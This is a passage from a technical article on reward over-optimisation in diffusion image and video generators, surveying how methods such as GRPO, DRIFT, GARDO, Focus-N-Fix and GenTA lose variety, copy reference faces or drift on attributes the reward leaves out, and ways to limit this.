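Lost variety is easier to trace to training because researchers can compare sets of images from before and after. Liu, Li and colleagues did this for several training methods, including their own, DRIFT, and GRPO, the group-comparison method behind Flow-GRPO. The table shows their results with PickScore as the reward. DreamSim diversity uses a visual-similarity network to measure how much the images differ, and the Vendi score is roughly the number of distinct images in a set.

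| | Reward (rescaled) | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable Diffusion 1.5** | 0.27 | 0.75 | 79.0 |
| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 36.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 43.7 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 44.9 |
| **Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium** | 0.17 | 0.65 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.38 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.40 | 39.1 |
| DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.47 | 44.0 |

GRPO roughly halved the variety of images from both generators, by both measures. DRIFT is designed to prevent this in three ways. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a group without outlying scores, it adds random noise to the prompt's internal representation, and it gives a bonus to images that differ from the rest of their group.

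DRIFT kept more variety than GRPO while reaching a much higher reward. But DRIFT used DreamSim to calculate its bonus, so the Vendi score is a fairer test. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT's Vendi score was only slightly higher than that of GRPO with a KL penalty, and both were far below the base model's.

In *ImageReFL* (2025), Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues found a simpler way to keep some of the variety. They first trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 with ReFL, which sends the reward's gradient through only one late denoising step. As the score rose, the faces became more alike and spots of light appeared in the backgrounds. So identity changed with the score, even though it wasn't an explicit part of the reward.

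The early denoising steps settle the composition and pose, so Sorokin and colleagues let the original generator carry out those steps and switched to the trained one for the rest. They also changed the training with a method called ImageReFL, which partly noises real photographs and trains the generator to denoise them into images with a higher score, so it learns to make its improvements in the late steps. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the original generator could then carry out 30 of the 40 steps.

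ImageReFL scored 0.220 and ReFL 0.172 on a measure of how much images for the same prompt differ, while ImageReFL's HPSv2.1 score was only slightly lower, at 37.0 compared with 37.8. With the larger generator SDXL, the variety scores were 0.212 for ImageReFL and 0.153 for ReFL. The comparison has no figure for the untrained generators, so it doesn't show how much variety was still missing. Twenty participants cast 4,800 votes. ImageReFL won on variety in all four combinations of generator and reward, with 69% to 77% of the votes, and on attractiveness in three of the four.

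This handover protects particular attributes better than a general penalty does, because the reward-trained weights are not used in the early steps. It is less likely to protect attributes that late steps can still change, such as skin texture. The designer also has to keep two sets of weights.

### What a KL penalty protects

Early stopping and a KL penalty were already the two usual remedies when *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) reviewed the field. The penalty limits how much the generator's output changes overall, but it doesn't keep any particular attribute from changing.

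In the portrait example, training with the flawless age scorer and $\beta$ = 0.5 leads to a KL divergence of 0.47 from the base model. Suppose the designer wants just as many old faces but with men still at 52%. The closest generator to the base model that meets both conditions has a KL divergence of 0.54, because it has to draw fewer men within each age group. The penalty is therefore higher for keeping the gender mix than for letting it shift. A KL divergence of 0.47 would also be enough to raise the share of men from 52% to about 95% if the whole change went into gender.

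In theory, the penalty should still reduce the overall damage. No distribution with the same average score is closer to the base model than $p^*$, because a closer one would do better on the objective that $p^*$ maximises. An unpenalised run that stops at the same score may have moved further from the base model than necessary.

In practice, the penalty's advantage seems small. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that runs with and without a penalty had similar faults once they reached similar rewards, and concluded that the penalty mainly slows training. They compared the images by eye, but the figures for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also suggest a small advantage. GRPO reached almost exactly the same reward with and without the penalty, and the penalty preserved less than a tenth of the variety lost without it.

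The right penalty strength is also hard to find. When Jena and colleagues trained on PickScore and HPSv2, a KL weight of 10 gave good images with SDXL but ruined those from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which did best at 0.1. Each weight they tried required a separate 32-GPU-hour training run. A weight that suits one reward may fail with another, because the formula depends on the gap between scores, divided by $\beta$. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a version of this for language models, showing that almost all the probability ends up on the best strategy if its lead is large enough, even with a fixed penalty.

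### Faults in the training method

Some over-optimisation comes from the training algorithm. Flow-GRPO has a safeguard called clipping, which compares the probability of each denoising step before and after an update. Once the ratio of the two leaves a narrow band around 1, the algorithm stops pushing the probability further in that direction. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *GRPO-Guard* that this safeguard works badly in flow models because the ratios are usually already below 1.

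If an update shifts the expected result of a step by $\Delta\mu$, and the step adds random noise of size $s$, the logarithm of the ratio averages

$$-\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2s^2}.$$

When the shift is half the size of the noise, a typical ratio is $e^{-0.125} \approx 0.88$. The ratios for steps behind high-scoring images therefore rarely reach the upper limit, so clipping rarely stops training from reinforcing those steps. Wang and colleagues rescaled the ratios so that clipping works as intended. At a similar proxy score, their method's gold score stayed stable, whereas Flow-GRPO's fell steadily.

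GRPO divides by the spread of scores in a group, which can worsen side effects late in training. Four portraits that score 0.500, 0.501, 0.502 and 0.503 end up with the same values, from −1.34 to +1.34, as four that score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. So once all the faces look old, anything that still changes the score slightly, such as the lighting or the person's gender, influences training as much as age did at the start.

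He, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *GARDO* that leaving out this division helped a little. Their full method also limits the KL penalty to the most suspicious images, the roughly 10% that the reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. It gives extra weight to high-scoring images that differ from the rest of their group. It occasionally replaces the base model in the penalty with a recent copy of the generator.

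He, Ye and colleagues tested GARDO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a reward for correct object counts, colours and positions. Each run lasted 2,000 steps.

| | Reward | Variety | HPSv3 (not trained on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 21.8 | 9.70 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 15.6 | 6.73 |
| GRPO with KL penalty, no division by spread | 0.81 | 21.7 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 25.0 | 9.27 |

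GARDO matched the highest reward and still produced more variety than the base model, although its HPSv3 score fell slightly. So training can raise the reward a lot without reducing variety, at least when the reward constrains so little of the picture. The third explanation therefore has to include how training raises the reward, as well as how far.

Replacing the base model as the penalty's reference could make demographic side effects harder to reverse. If the share of men has already drifted from 52% to 70%, the new reference also draws 70% men, and the penalty then discourages a return to 52%.

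### When the side effects begin

Image quality worsens as training continues, as the third explanation predicts, though it can collapse quickly. In *CoRe* (2026), a video generator trained on a fixed reward began producing blurry output around step 15 and grid-like patterns by step 24, and it collapsed by step 100.

A second run included an ordinary training loss to anchor the generator, and it lasted much longer. Over 1,000 steps, its reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 and its image quality fell only from 67.9 to 64.2. The anchor prevented the obvious damage to image quality, but a measure of how much movement the videos contained still fell from 68 to 28.

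Other side effects appear too early for this explanation. Liang, Zhang and Yang found that a reward for correct objects could make backgrounds disappear very early in training. Adding HPS as a second reward delayed the problem and made it milder, but it could still return with enough training, so they also recommend stopping early. The shift towards attractive faces that Mannering and colleagues measured took only 20 steps of noise optimisation. Stopping early enough to prevent such a shift could also lose most of the improvement the designer wanted.

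Existing studies provide less evidence about when shifts in race and gender occur. Magid and colleagues classified the people in their images at the start and end of noise optimisation, and Cai and colleagues compared videos from before and after training. Neither comparison shows whether the shift came in the first few steps or the last few.

A designer can check for over-optimisation by saving the generator at regular intervals and plotting the share of men against the share of old faces. In the portrait example, the flawless scorer would produce a straight line with a slope of 0.35. A scorer that adds 0.3 for men would produce a steeper line from the start, with a slope of about 0.74. With over-optimisation, the share of men would follow the 0.35 line for a while and then rise above or fall below it.

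The point where it leaves the line is a sensible place to stop training. If it never leaves the line, stopping sooner keeps the share of men down only because the model produces fewer old faces.

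## Fourth explanation: the reward leaves out what should stay the same

Suppose the designer has a portrait of a young woman in a kitchen and wants to see the same woman in the same kitchen, but older. A reward for apparent age scores only how old the person looks. A different old woman in an office gets the same score, so the reward doesn't penalize the generator for changing the woman or the room. According to the fourth explanation, the generator and the scorer may both work as intended, and the problem is that the objective leaves out what should stay the same.

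Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with a robot that has to move a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path and the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. An objective that covers only one part of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no value, so even a tiny advantage can justify a lot of damage. Amodei and colleagues also expect such damage to be bad on average, because the existing state of the world may reflect what people want. This reasoning applies well to the kitchen portrait, which the designer chose, but less well to a random portrait, where nobody chose the colour of the wall.

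An attribute the reward leaves out can drift, because changing it doesn't affect the score. Training can also change it to raise the score a little. Drift has no consistent direction, so kitchens might become offices in one training run and gardens in another. A designer can therefore look for drift by training several times with different random numbers. The shift towards White faces that Magid and colleagues found with HPS had a clear direction, so an omission alone doesn't explain it.

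Side effects are also easy to blame on omissions, because adding the right term to the reward would prevent almost any side effect, whatever caused it. A successful fix of this kind is therefore weak evidence for this explanation.

### A theorem about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved when an incomplete objective must end badly. They describe the world by $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states are possible. $C$ also rises with each attribute, so once a state reaches the limit, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$. The reward depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and rises with each of those, and the optimiser continues until the reward reaches its maximum.

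If this process reaches a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest value. If one were still above that value, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed budget to raise a rewarded attribute, and get a higher score.

The lowest value may still be tolerable, so the main theorem also assumes that, for every utility level $u$, the states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, any state that is extreme enough is either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any $u$, however low, optimising any incomplete reward eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below, provided that an attribute the reward leaves out can fall far enough. If the assumption fails, at least one incomplete reward can be optimised without this result.

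For example, let $a$ measure how old the woman looks and $l$ how much she still looks like herself, with neither able to fall below 0. The designer values a picture at $a + l$, the generator can only make pictures with $a^2 + l^2 \le 100$, and the reward is $a$ alone. If training wastes none of the budget, it goes through these stages:

| | Age $a$ (the reward) | Likeness $l$ | Value to the designer |
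|---|---|---|---|
| Original portrait | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Budget used up | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Best balance | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Further training | 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| Highest reward | 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the portrait can age without losing likeness, because the original leaves some of the budget unused. After that, each gain in age reduces likeness. The reward keeps rising past the best balance of age and likeness, until the woman is unrecognisable and the picture is worth less to the designer than the original. The loss is small only because likeness can't fall below 0.

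Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the problem disappears if the optimiser keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. In the example, holding likeness at 8 gives a picture worth 14, almost the best possible. They say this is difficult in practice because the set of unmentioned attributes is presumably large and unknown.

Another solution is to keep changing the reward. At each stage, the designer rewards whichever attributes add the most utility per unit of budget. Age adds $1/(2a)$ per unit and likeness adds $1/(2l)$, so she should stop rewarding age once $a$ exceeds $l$. This works if the optimiser wastes no resources and moves slowly enough for her to react.

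A later paper, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), proves that for any margin of error in specifying an objective, however small, some objective within that margin is catastrophic. Not every flawed objective is catastrophic, though, and the proof doesn't show how often training would produce one that is.

### Which assumptions hold for image generators

A reward for one attribute is incomplete, and a long run with no KL penalty comes close to optimising without limit. The other assumptions fit this case less well.

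Utility should rise with every attribute, but the designer wants the kitchen to stay the same. Defining the attribute as closeness to the original solves this problem, but it also limits how much utility can be lost. Once the portrait shows a stranger, making the face even less like the original is hardly worse. The claim about unlimited losses therefore doesn't apply here.

The shared budget matters most, but only some rewards have one. When Black and colleagues rewarded small files, the animal and the background detail had to share a limited number of bytes, and the backgrounds disappeared, much as the theorem predicts. But an old woman takes up no more of the picture in a kitchen than in an office, so a shared budget doesn't affect the choice between those settings.

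Adding a KL penalty can limit how much training changes the generator. In the earlier portrait example, keeping the gender mix would have required some of the allowed change, so the penalty favored letting the mix change. This only happens with attributes that the generator already links to age. For the kitchen, drift seems the more likely problem.

### Comparing each image with its original

A designer could add a penalty for changing each thing that should stay the same, but nobody can list them all. Someone who thinks of the face and the wall may forget the earrings, the lighting or the expression. Amodei and colleagues make the same point about robots, which can break vases but can also short out an electrical socket or damage a wall.

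One proposal is to penalise change itself. A robot that minimised any difference from the room's initial state would also resist changes made by other people, so it's better to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define, because suddenly stopping while carrying a heavy box is hardly passive.

With an image generator, the comparison is easy. The base model, given the same prompt and the same random numbers, produces the picture that would have existed without the reward. Similarity to that picture can stand in for the list. (Training for demographic balance can use the same idea, with the general-purpose image networks CLIP and DINO measuring the similarity.)

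A KL penalty on finished images does not keep each starting point tied to its original portrait, because it depends only on how often the generator makes each picture. Two starting points could swap portraits without changing the penalty. The usual step-by-step penalty discourages such a swap because it compares what the original and fine-tuned generators do to the same noisy image.

Keeping each person the same would also keep the gender mix. If every portrait in the earlier example turned into an older version of the same person, men would still make up 52% of the total, but their share of old faces would fall from 80% to 52%. In the same-age comparison, this would appear as a change that correlation can't explain, even though it's what the designer wants.

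The difficulty is then choosing a measure of similarity. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan may count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the measure. Likewise, if a woman in an image turns her head, thousands of pixels change, but she is still the same person.

### Changing only the faulty region

Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, measure similarity pixel by pixel, but only outside the part of the image that needs correcting. In each round of training, their program draws starting noise and makes two images from it, $\hat{I}_0$ with the original weights and $\hat{I}$ with the current ones. It marks the problem regions of $\hat{I}_0$ with a mask $M$, which is 1 inside them and 0 elsewhere. Training then raises

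$$r(\hat{I}, c) - \beta \,\big\|(1 - M) \odot (\hat{I}_0 - \hat{I})\big\|_F.$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the prompt, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and the double bars mean the square root of the summed squared differences. Changes inside the mask therefore carry no penalty.

For artifacts such as distorted fingers, the mask comes from a reward model that outputs a heatmap along with its score. The classifier for over-sexualised content has no heatmap, so the researchers use its gradient to find the pixels that most affect its score. They keep the areas with high values and expand them slightly. After training, the generator needs no mask because the corrections are part of its weights.

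Xing and colleagues compared the method with plain DRaFT on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each reward, they picked 100 prompts on which the original generator did badly, and 11 people compared each new image with the original. The percentages count prompts on which a clear majority of people agreed.

| | DRaFT | Focus-N-Fix |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward against over-sexualisation** | | |
| Less sexualised | 59% | 69% |
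| More sexualised | 11% | 1% |
| More artifacts or worse match with the prompt | 52% | 26% |
| **Reward against artifacts** | | |
| Fewer artifacts | 54% | 56% |
| More artifacts | 23% | 7% |
| Worse match with the prompt | 23% | 7% |

Focus-N-Fix corrected the target problem at least as often as DRaFT and did less damage elsewhere, so its smaller side effects don't seem to come from weaker training. DRaFT sometimes avoided a fault by redrawing the scene, for example by removing the text from a coffee mug instead of correcting the letters. The original images were bad, so redrawing should often have improved them by chance, which would have favoured DRaFT.

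The images also stayed much closer to the originals. With the over-sexualisation reward, LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, was 0.18 for Focus-N-Fix and 0.59 for DRaFT. But Xing and colleagues chose $\beta$ partly to keep LPIPS below 0.2, so the votes are better evidence. They did not compare Focus-N-Fix with DRaFT plus a KL penalty, a comparison that would help designers choose between the two remedies.

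The method can't help with an attribute spread over the whole image. An oil-painting look, for example, changes every part of the picture, so the mask would have to cover everything. The penalty would then be zero, and the method would be the same as plain DRaFT. Xing and colleagues suggest training on such attributes first and correcting local faults afterwards. A missing object is also difficult to correct, because there may be no region to mark.

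The mask for apparent age would cover the woman's face. Her identity, race and perceived gender also depend largely on her face, so Focus-N-Fix would preserve the kitchen but allow those attributes to change.

### Rewarding the same face

A face-similarity reward protects the person. A face detector finds the face in the generated image and in a reference photograph. A face-recognition network $f$ turns each into a list of numbers, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two lists,

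$$r_{\text{id}} = \cos\big(f(\text{generated face}), f(\text{reference face})\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the network represents the faces identically and close to 0 when their representations are unrelated. Because such networks learn to recognise the same person in different photographs, they should be less sensitive to lighting or a turned head than a comparison of pixels would be.

In *ID-Aligner*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced a reward of this kind for generators that take a person's photograph as input. They added a second reward for attractive images and natural body structure. To make bad examples of bodies for training that reward model, they twisted poses at random and had a generator draw the distorted figures.

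With Stable Diffusion 1.5, training raised face similarity from 0.739 to 0.800, but the CLIP score for how well images matched the prompt fell from 22.0 to 20.6. With SDXL, face similarity rose from 0.512 to 0.619, and the CLIP score fell from 24.5 to 23.7. Chen and colleagues say that a model forced to focus on identity will inevitably overlook the prompt to some extent. The reward for face similarity therefore leaves out the match with the prompt, although the added aesthetic reward may also have contributed to the drop.

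When a picture shows several people and the reward only requires each generated face to resemble some reference face, two people can end up looking alike while a third is missing. *UMO* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds the best one-to-one match between generated and reference faces, then rewards similarity within each matched pair and penalises it in every other pairing. In tests with a single subject, face similarity rose from 47.9 to 80.9 (out of 100) for the generator UNO and from 62.4 to 91.6 for OmniGen2.

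For video, *Identity-GRPO* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the formula with a reward model trained on annotators' preferences about how well videos keep several people's identities. A survey, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), reports an 18.9% improvement in identity consistency. Such a model could learn that a person can smile or turn around and still look like the same person, but it could also learn the annotators' other preferences, as other preference models have.

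### Copying the photograph

A generator can most easily make a face resemble a reference photograph by copying the photograph, including its pose, expression and lighting. *WithAnyone* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much generators do this. In its benchmark, two real photographs of the same person had an average face similarity of 0.521, while images from InstantID and UMO had similarities of 0.734 and 0.732 to the reference photograph. The generated faces were more like the reference than another real photograph of the same person would be on average.

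To separate likeness from copying, the benchmark uses a second photograph of the person, the target, which shows what the prompt describes. If $\theta$ is the angle between two faces in the recognition network's representation, the copying score is

$$\frac{\theta(\text{generated, target}) - \theta(\text{generated, reference})}{\theta(\text{target, reference})}.$$

A perfect copy of the reference scores 1, and a perfect match with the target scores −1. UMO's average similarities correspond to angles of 62.7° to the target and 42.9° to the reference, while the two real photographs are 58.6° apart. These angles give a score of (62.7 − 42.9) / 58.6 = 0.34, close to the published 0.36, which is the average of the scores for individual cases.

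UNO and OmniGen2, the two generators that Cheng and colleagues trained, both scored 0.14 for copying before this training. Training on face similarity therefore seems to have more than doubled the score. The reward also improved likeness, with similarity to the target photograph rising from 0.304 for UNO and 0.365 for OmniGen2 to 0.458 for UMO.

Xu and colleagues instead mainly blame training in which the reference and the target are the same picture. A generator trained only to reproduce its input will learn to copy it. They trained their own model partly on pairs of different photographs of the same person, with a term that compared the result with the target. It matched the target about as well as InstantID did (0.460 against 0.464), but its copying score was 0.144, compared with 0.337 for InstantID.

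*AnyPhoto* (2026) also found that training only to reconstruct the picture strengthened copying. A face-similarity term did not fix this on its own, but it did when combined with a module that could pick out the identity-related parts of the reference. So whether a face-similarity term causes copying depends partly on the design of the rest of the system.

The clearest test of such a reward comes from video. In *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a generator that turns a photograph into a video. The reward was the average similarity between each generated face and all the faces in a real video of the person. Those faces vary in angle and expression, so no single frame is the ideal answer. The researchers also used a KL penalty. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged whether the face in each video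 was unnaturally rigid.

| | Similarity to the input photograph | Videos with rigid faces |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.578 | 7% |
| Pool of faces and KL penalty | 0.694 | 10% |
| KL penalty, no pool | 0.739 | 52% |
| Pool, no KL penalty | 0.754 | 58% |

The runs with the highest similarity had the worst videos. People in them kept the expression from the photograph, sometimes even when the prompt called for a change, such as opening their eyes. The pool made a large difference even with the KL penalty in place, so the choice of what to compare matters as well as the amount of optimisation. With the penalty at a tenth of the chosen strength, 52% of the videos had rigid faces. At ten times the chosen strength, 9% did, but similarity reached only 0.637.

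Shen and colleagues' reward preserves a face, and they leave jewellery, accessories and clothing to future work. The original objection about incomplete lists therefore still applies to the rest of the person.

### Making the same person look older

Ageing is a hard case for any similarity penalty because some of the change is intended. The woman's skin should wrinkle and her hair may turn grey. A pixel penalty would penalise grey hair just as it would a different wall. Face similarity comes closer to what the designer wants, but a face-recognition network may still give a lower score to a person who looks forty years older.

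Suppose there are three possible portraits, and the designer adds the age score to the face similarity. The numbers are invented.

| | Age score | Similarity to the original | Age only | Age + similarity | Age + similarity, counted up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged portrait | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | **1.3** | 0.8 |
| Same woman, older | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | **1.2** |
| Different old woman | 0.9 | 0.1 | **0.9** | 1.0 | 1.0 |

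The stranger scores highest when the reward measures age alone. When the similarity is added in full, the unchanged portrait scores highest. Only the last reward gives the older version of the same woman the highest score, because it counts similarity only up to the level needed to recognise her. That limit, 0.5, is roughly the similarity between two real photographs of one person in *WithAnyone*. Photographs taken forty years apart may well be less similar, so a designer would need such pairs to set the limit properly.

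The conflict appears in face ageing, where Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *AgeBooth* that generators built to keep a person's identity struggle to control age accurately. They fine-tune the generator for particular ages and blend the resulting add-ons to produce the ages in between, without using a reward.

*TimeWeaver* (2026), a method for restoring damaged portraits, had a similar problem. Its model preserved identity strongly but needed extra guidance to produce a requested age. The method compares the model's predictions for a prompt that specifies an age and for a generic prompt, then uses the difference to guide the image. That difference should mostly reflect age, but it will also reflect whatever else the generator associates with being old, such as being a man.

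*Face Time Traveller* (2026) adds identity-related details of the person to the prompt before changing the age, so fewer attributes remain unmentioned. This helps only with details that words can describe.

A single similarity limit may also suit some people better than others. In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026), most models lost more face similarity when editing old faces in one dataset, but another dataset showed no clear age trend. If the loss is partly due to how the recognition network measures similarity, the same limit would be stricter for older faces, and training would teach the model to change older people less than younger ones.

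A designer who wanted both the woman and the kitchen to stay the same could combine the two repairs, using a pixel penalty outside the head and a limited similarity reward for the face. The penalty would also have to exempt her hair, neck and hands, since they age too. In the exempt area, the similarity reward would preserve only the features the face-recognition network uses to tell people apart, so her expression and earrings could still change.

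## Which explanation fits when a style or body type is rewarded

A pixel penalty doesn't help with an oil-painting look, but a designer can still improve the scorer or limit how strongly training optimizes for its score. If side effects shrink when she changes only the scorer, that supports the second explanation, and if they shrink when she changes only the optimization strength, that supports the third.

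In *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation*, Weng, Liang and colleagues (2026) made both changes and tested them separately. They used their method, GenTA, to reward the attributes "Vintage Faded", "Oil Painting" and "Muscular" in images from a generator called Z-Image, and the look of Japanese anime in video.

### A scorer trained on matched examples

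Each GenTA scorer is a small network that rates one attribute. For the image attributes, it learned from about 60,000 real images, of which roughly 1,000 had the attribute. The images with the attribute can easily differ from the rest in other ways. If most of the oil paintings show landscapes and most of the other images show people, the scorer can learn to reward landscapes.

GenTA tries to prevent this in four steps:

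1. The base model makes thousands of pairs of images from the same prompt and starting noise, one with an extra sentence asking for the attribute and one without.
2. A program compares every real image with these generated ones. Training then favours real images that resemble what the generator can draw. It leaves out images that lack the attribute but resemble only the pictures made with the extra sentence, because they are ambiguous.
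3. For each real image with the attribute, the program looks for up to ten real images without it that have similar content. Descriptive tags, such as subject and scene, count for half of the similarity, and visual appearance counts for the other half. The program ignores tags of the same kind as the attribute, so an oil painting of a harbour can match a photograph of one.
4. The scorer learns to tell the two groups apart, using the original labels.

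### A reward that levels off

GenTA also changes how much a higher score is worth. If $R$ is the scorer's output, training raises

$$B(R) = -\eta \log\left(1 + e^{(T-R)/\eta}\right)$$

instead of $R$ itself. $T$ is the target level, and $\eta$ sets how gradually the reward levels off. The slope is

$$\frac{dB}{dR} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(T-R)/\eta}}.$$

Training pushes with 88% of its normal strength when the score is $2\eta$ below the target $T$, 50% when it is at the target, and 12% when it is $2\eta$ above. Weng and colleagues set $T$ so that three quarters of the real examples with the attribute score below it. An image therefore has to score higher for oil painting than three quarters of real oil paintings before the push falls to half.

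Group-comparison methods such as Flow-GRPO usually divide by the spread of each group's scores. That would undo the levelling, so GenTA divides by a scale shared across groups.

Two separate KL penalties are meant to keep the attribute from appearing when nobody asks for it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_T\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{T} + \lambda_N\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}^{N}.$$

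For prompts that request the attribute ($T$), the generator receives the reward and a penalty, weighted 0.03, for moving away from a copy of itself saved early in training. For neutral prompts ($N$), it receives only a penalty, weighted 0.1, for moving away from the original base model.

Both penalties compare predictions only at the last generation step, which seems too late to protect the composition. Weng and colleagues report no run without the penalties, so the penalties' effect is hard to judge.

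### What else changed in the images

Weng and colleagues measured each attribute with separate networks trained on labelled real images. A strength of 50 means an image shows the attribute about as clearly as the median image the base model produces when asked for it. Q-Align, an automatic rater, scored image quality on a scale up to 5, and VQAScore measured how well images matched the prompt.

| Scorer's training examples | Muscular: strength | Quality | Prompt match | Oil Painting: strength | Quality | Prompt match |
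|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 51.8 | 4.83 | 0.706 | 51.3 | 4.42 | 0.730 |
| Real images, unmatched | 57.3 | 4.75 | 0.684 | 74.5 | 3.91 | 0.687 |
| Generated pairs only | 55.0 | 4.57 | 0.680 | 67.1 | 3.73 | 0.684 |
| Real, matched for content only | 57.4 | 4.81 | 0.700 | 73.5 | 3.89 | 0.677 |
| Real, matched to the generator only | 59.2 | 4.70 | 0.697 | 73.8 | 3.90 | 0.683 |
| Full GenTA scorer | 62.9 | 4.82 | 0.720 | 76.1 | 4.04 | 0.697 |

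With the full scorer, people became more muscular, quality held steady, and the images matched the prompt slightly better. Oil paintings became much more painterly, but their quality and match with the prompt fell.

All the trained generators in the table were trained with the same method for the same number of steps. The scorer trained on generated pairs produced the smallest gain in both attributes and the largest loss of quality. If the damage came only from pushing an attribute too far, the images with the strongest attribute should have lost the most quality, so this result suggests that the scorer contributed. The evidence is not conclusive, because one scorer can change a generator more than another in the same number of steps, and Weng and colleagues don't report how far each generator moved from the base model.

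The generated pairs fail even though both images in a pair come from the same prompt and the same noise. The images still differ in everything the generator associates with the extra sentence, and the scorer can learn to reward those differences. For example, if asking for a muscular person also makes the base model draw a gym, the scorer can learn to reward gyms.

Content matching on its own had mixed results. For Muscular, it recovered most of the quality that the unmatched scorer had lost, with no loss of strength. For Oil Painting, it didn't help. For Vintage Faded, it raised quality from 3.88 to 4.10 but lowered strength from 72.9 to 67.8. The two kinds of matching worked best together, except for Vintage Faded, where matching only to the generator gave the strongest effect.

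### Does the quality rater dislike paintings?

Perhaps the oil paintings were fine and Q-Align scores paintings lower in general. The base model's results suggest that it does. Before any training, its images scored 4.68 for neutral prompts, but 4.42 when the prompt asked for an oil painting and 4.45 when it asked for a faded vintage look. Asking for muscular people did not lower the score. The base model might also draw oil paintings poorly, but the similar drop for faded pictures fits the explanation that Q-Align penalizes low contrast.

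The trained generator also kept its general ability. On neutral prompts, the quality score after oil-painting training was 4.64, almost the same as before, and the prompt-match score rose from 0.708 to 0.721.

A rater's bias against paintings can't explain all of the losses, however. The full scorer produced the most painterly images, so such a bias should have lowered their ratings the most. But their ratings fell by only 0.37 points, compared with 0.50 for the unmatched scorer and 0.69 for the generated pairs. So at least 0.13 points of the unmatched scorer's loss, about a quarter, and at least 0.32 points of the loss with generated pairs probably reflect real damage.

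The cause of the remaining 0.37 is unclear. The cause of the fall in prompt match is also unclear, because loose brushwork can make a small object harder to recognise even in a good painting. For Vintage Faded, which doesn't blur outlines, quality fell by a similar amount but prompt match barely changed (0.708 before and 0.709 after).

A simple check would be to run Q-Align on the real oil paintings in the training data. If they average about 4.0, the trained generator has matched their quality. Weng and colleagues don't report this check, and they didn't ask people to judge the images.

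Two automatic judges gave conflicting results on whether training improved the visual quality of the anime videos. VideoScore2's rating rose from 3.97 to 4.02, while VideoReward's fell from −0.08 to −0.16.

### Less motion in anime videos

The video experiments compare training with and without the levelled reward. Weng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter generator with VADER, a gradient method like DRaFT, and a 1.3-billion-parameter generator with Flow-GRPO. The motion figure is the share of videos with noticeable movement.

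| | Anime strength | Motion | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large generator** | 59.3 | 0.212 | 3.88 |
| VADER | 69.5 | 0.120 | 3.97 |
| VADER, levelled reward | 68.7 | 0.145 | 4.14 |
| **Small generator** | 61.7 | 0.120 | 3.85 |
| Flow-GRPO | 67.2 | 0.145 | 4.09 |
| Flow-GRPO, levelled reward | 71.7 | 0.280 | 4.08 |

VADER cut motion by more than 40%, and levelling the reward restored little of it. With 200 test prompts, the difference between 0.120 and 0.145 is five videos. If levelling does limit over-optimisation, then over-optimisation seems to be a small part of the problem.

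A learned correlation between anime and stillness doesn't seem to explain both generators' results. Before training, the large generator scored 0.347 for motion when the prompt didn't mention anime and 0.212 when it did. The small generator's scores were 0.325 and 0.120, a stronger association, yet its videos moved more after training.

A scorer bias toward still pictures doesn't explain the results well either, because it should reduce motion in both generators. In the large generator, motion fell with every version of the scorer, to between 0.090 and 0.145, whether or not the training examples were matched. The difference between the generators' results must come from the generator or the training method, but the experiment changed both at once. The levelled Flow-GRPO run also gave more weight to some denoising steps, and that change alone raised motion from 0.145 to 0.190.

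The third explanation fits a different side effect better: anime style in videos whose prompts don't ask for it. Levelling the reward reduced this leakage by 70% with VADER and 56% with Flow-GRPO. Under ordinary Flow-GRPO, the evaluator's anime score rose about 11% as much for neutral prompts as for anime prompts, compared with 3% under the levelled reward.

Late in training, the levelled reward slowed but did not stop the decline in image quality for Oil Painting and Vintage Faded. The third explanation predicts this slowing.

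### What changed in the muscular people?

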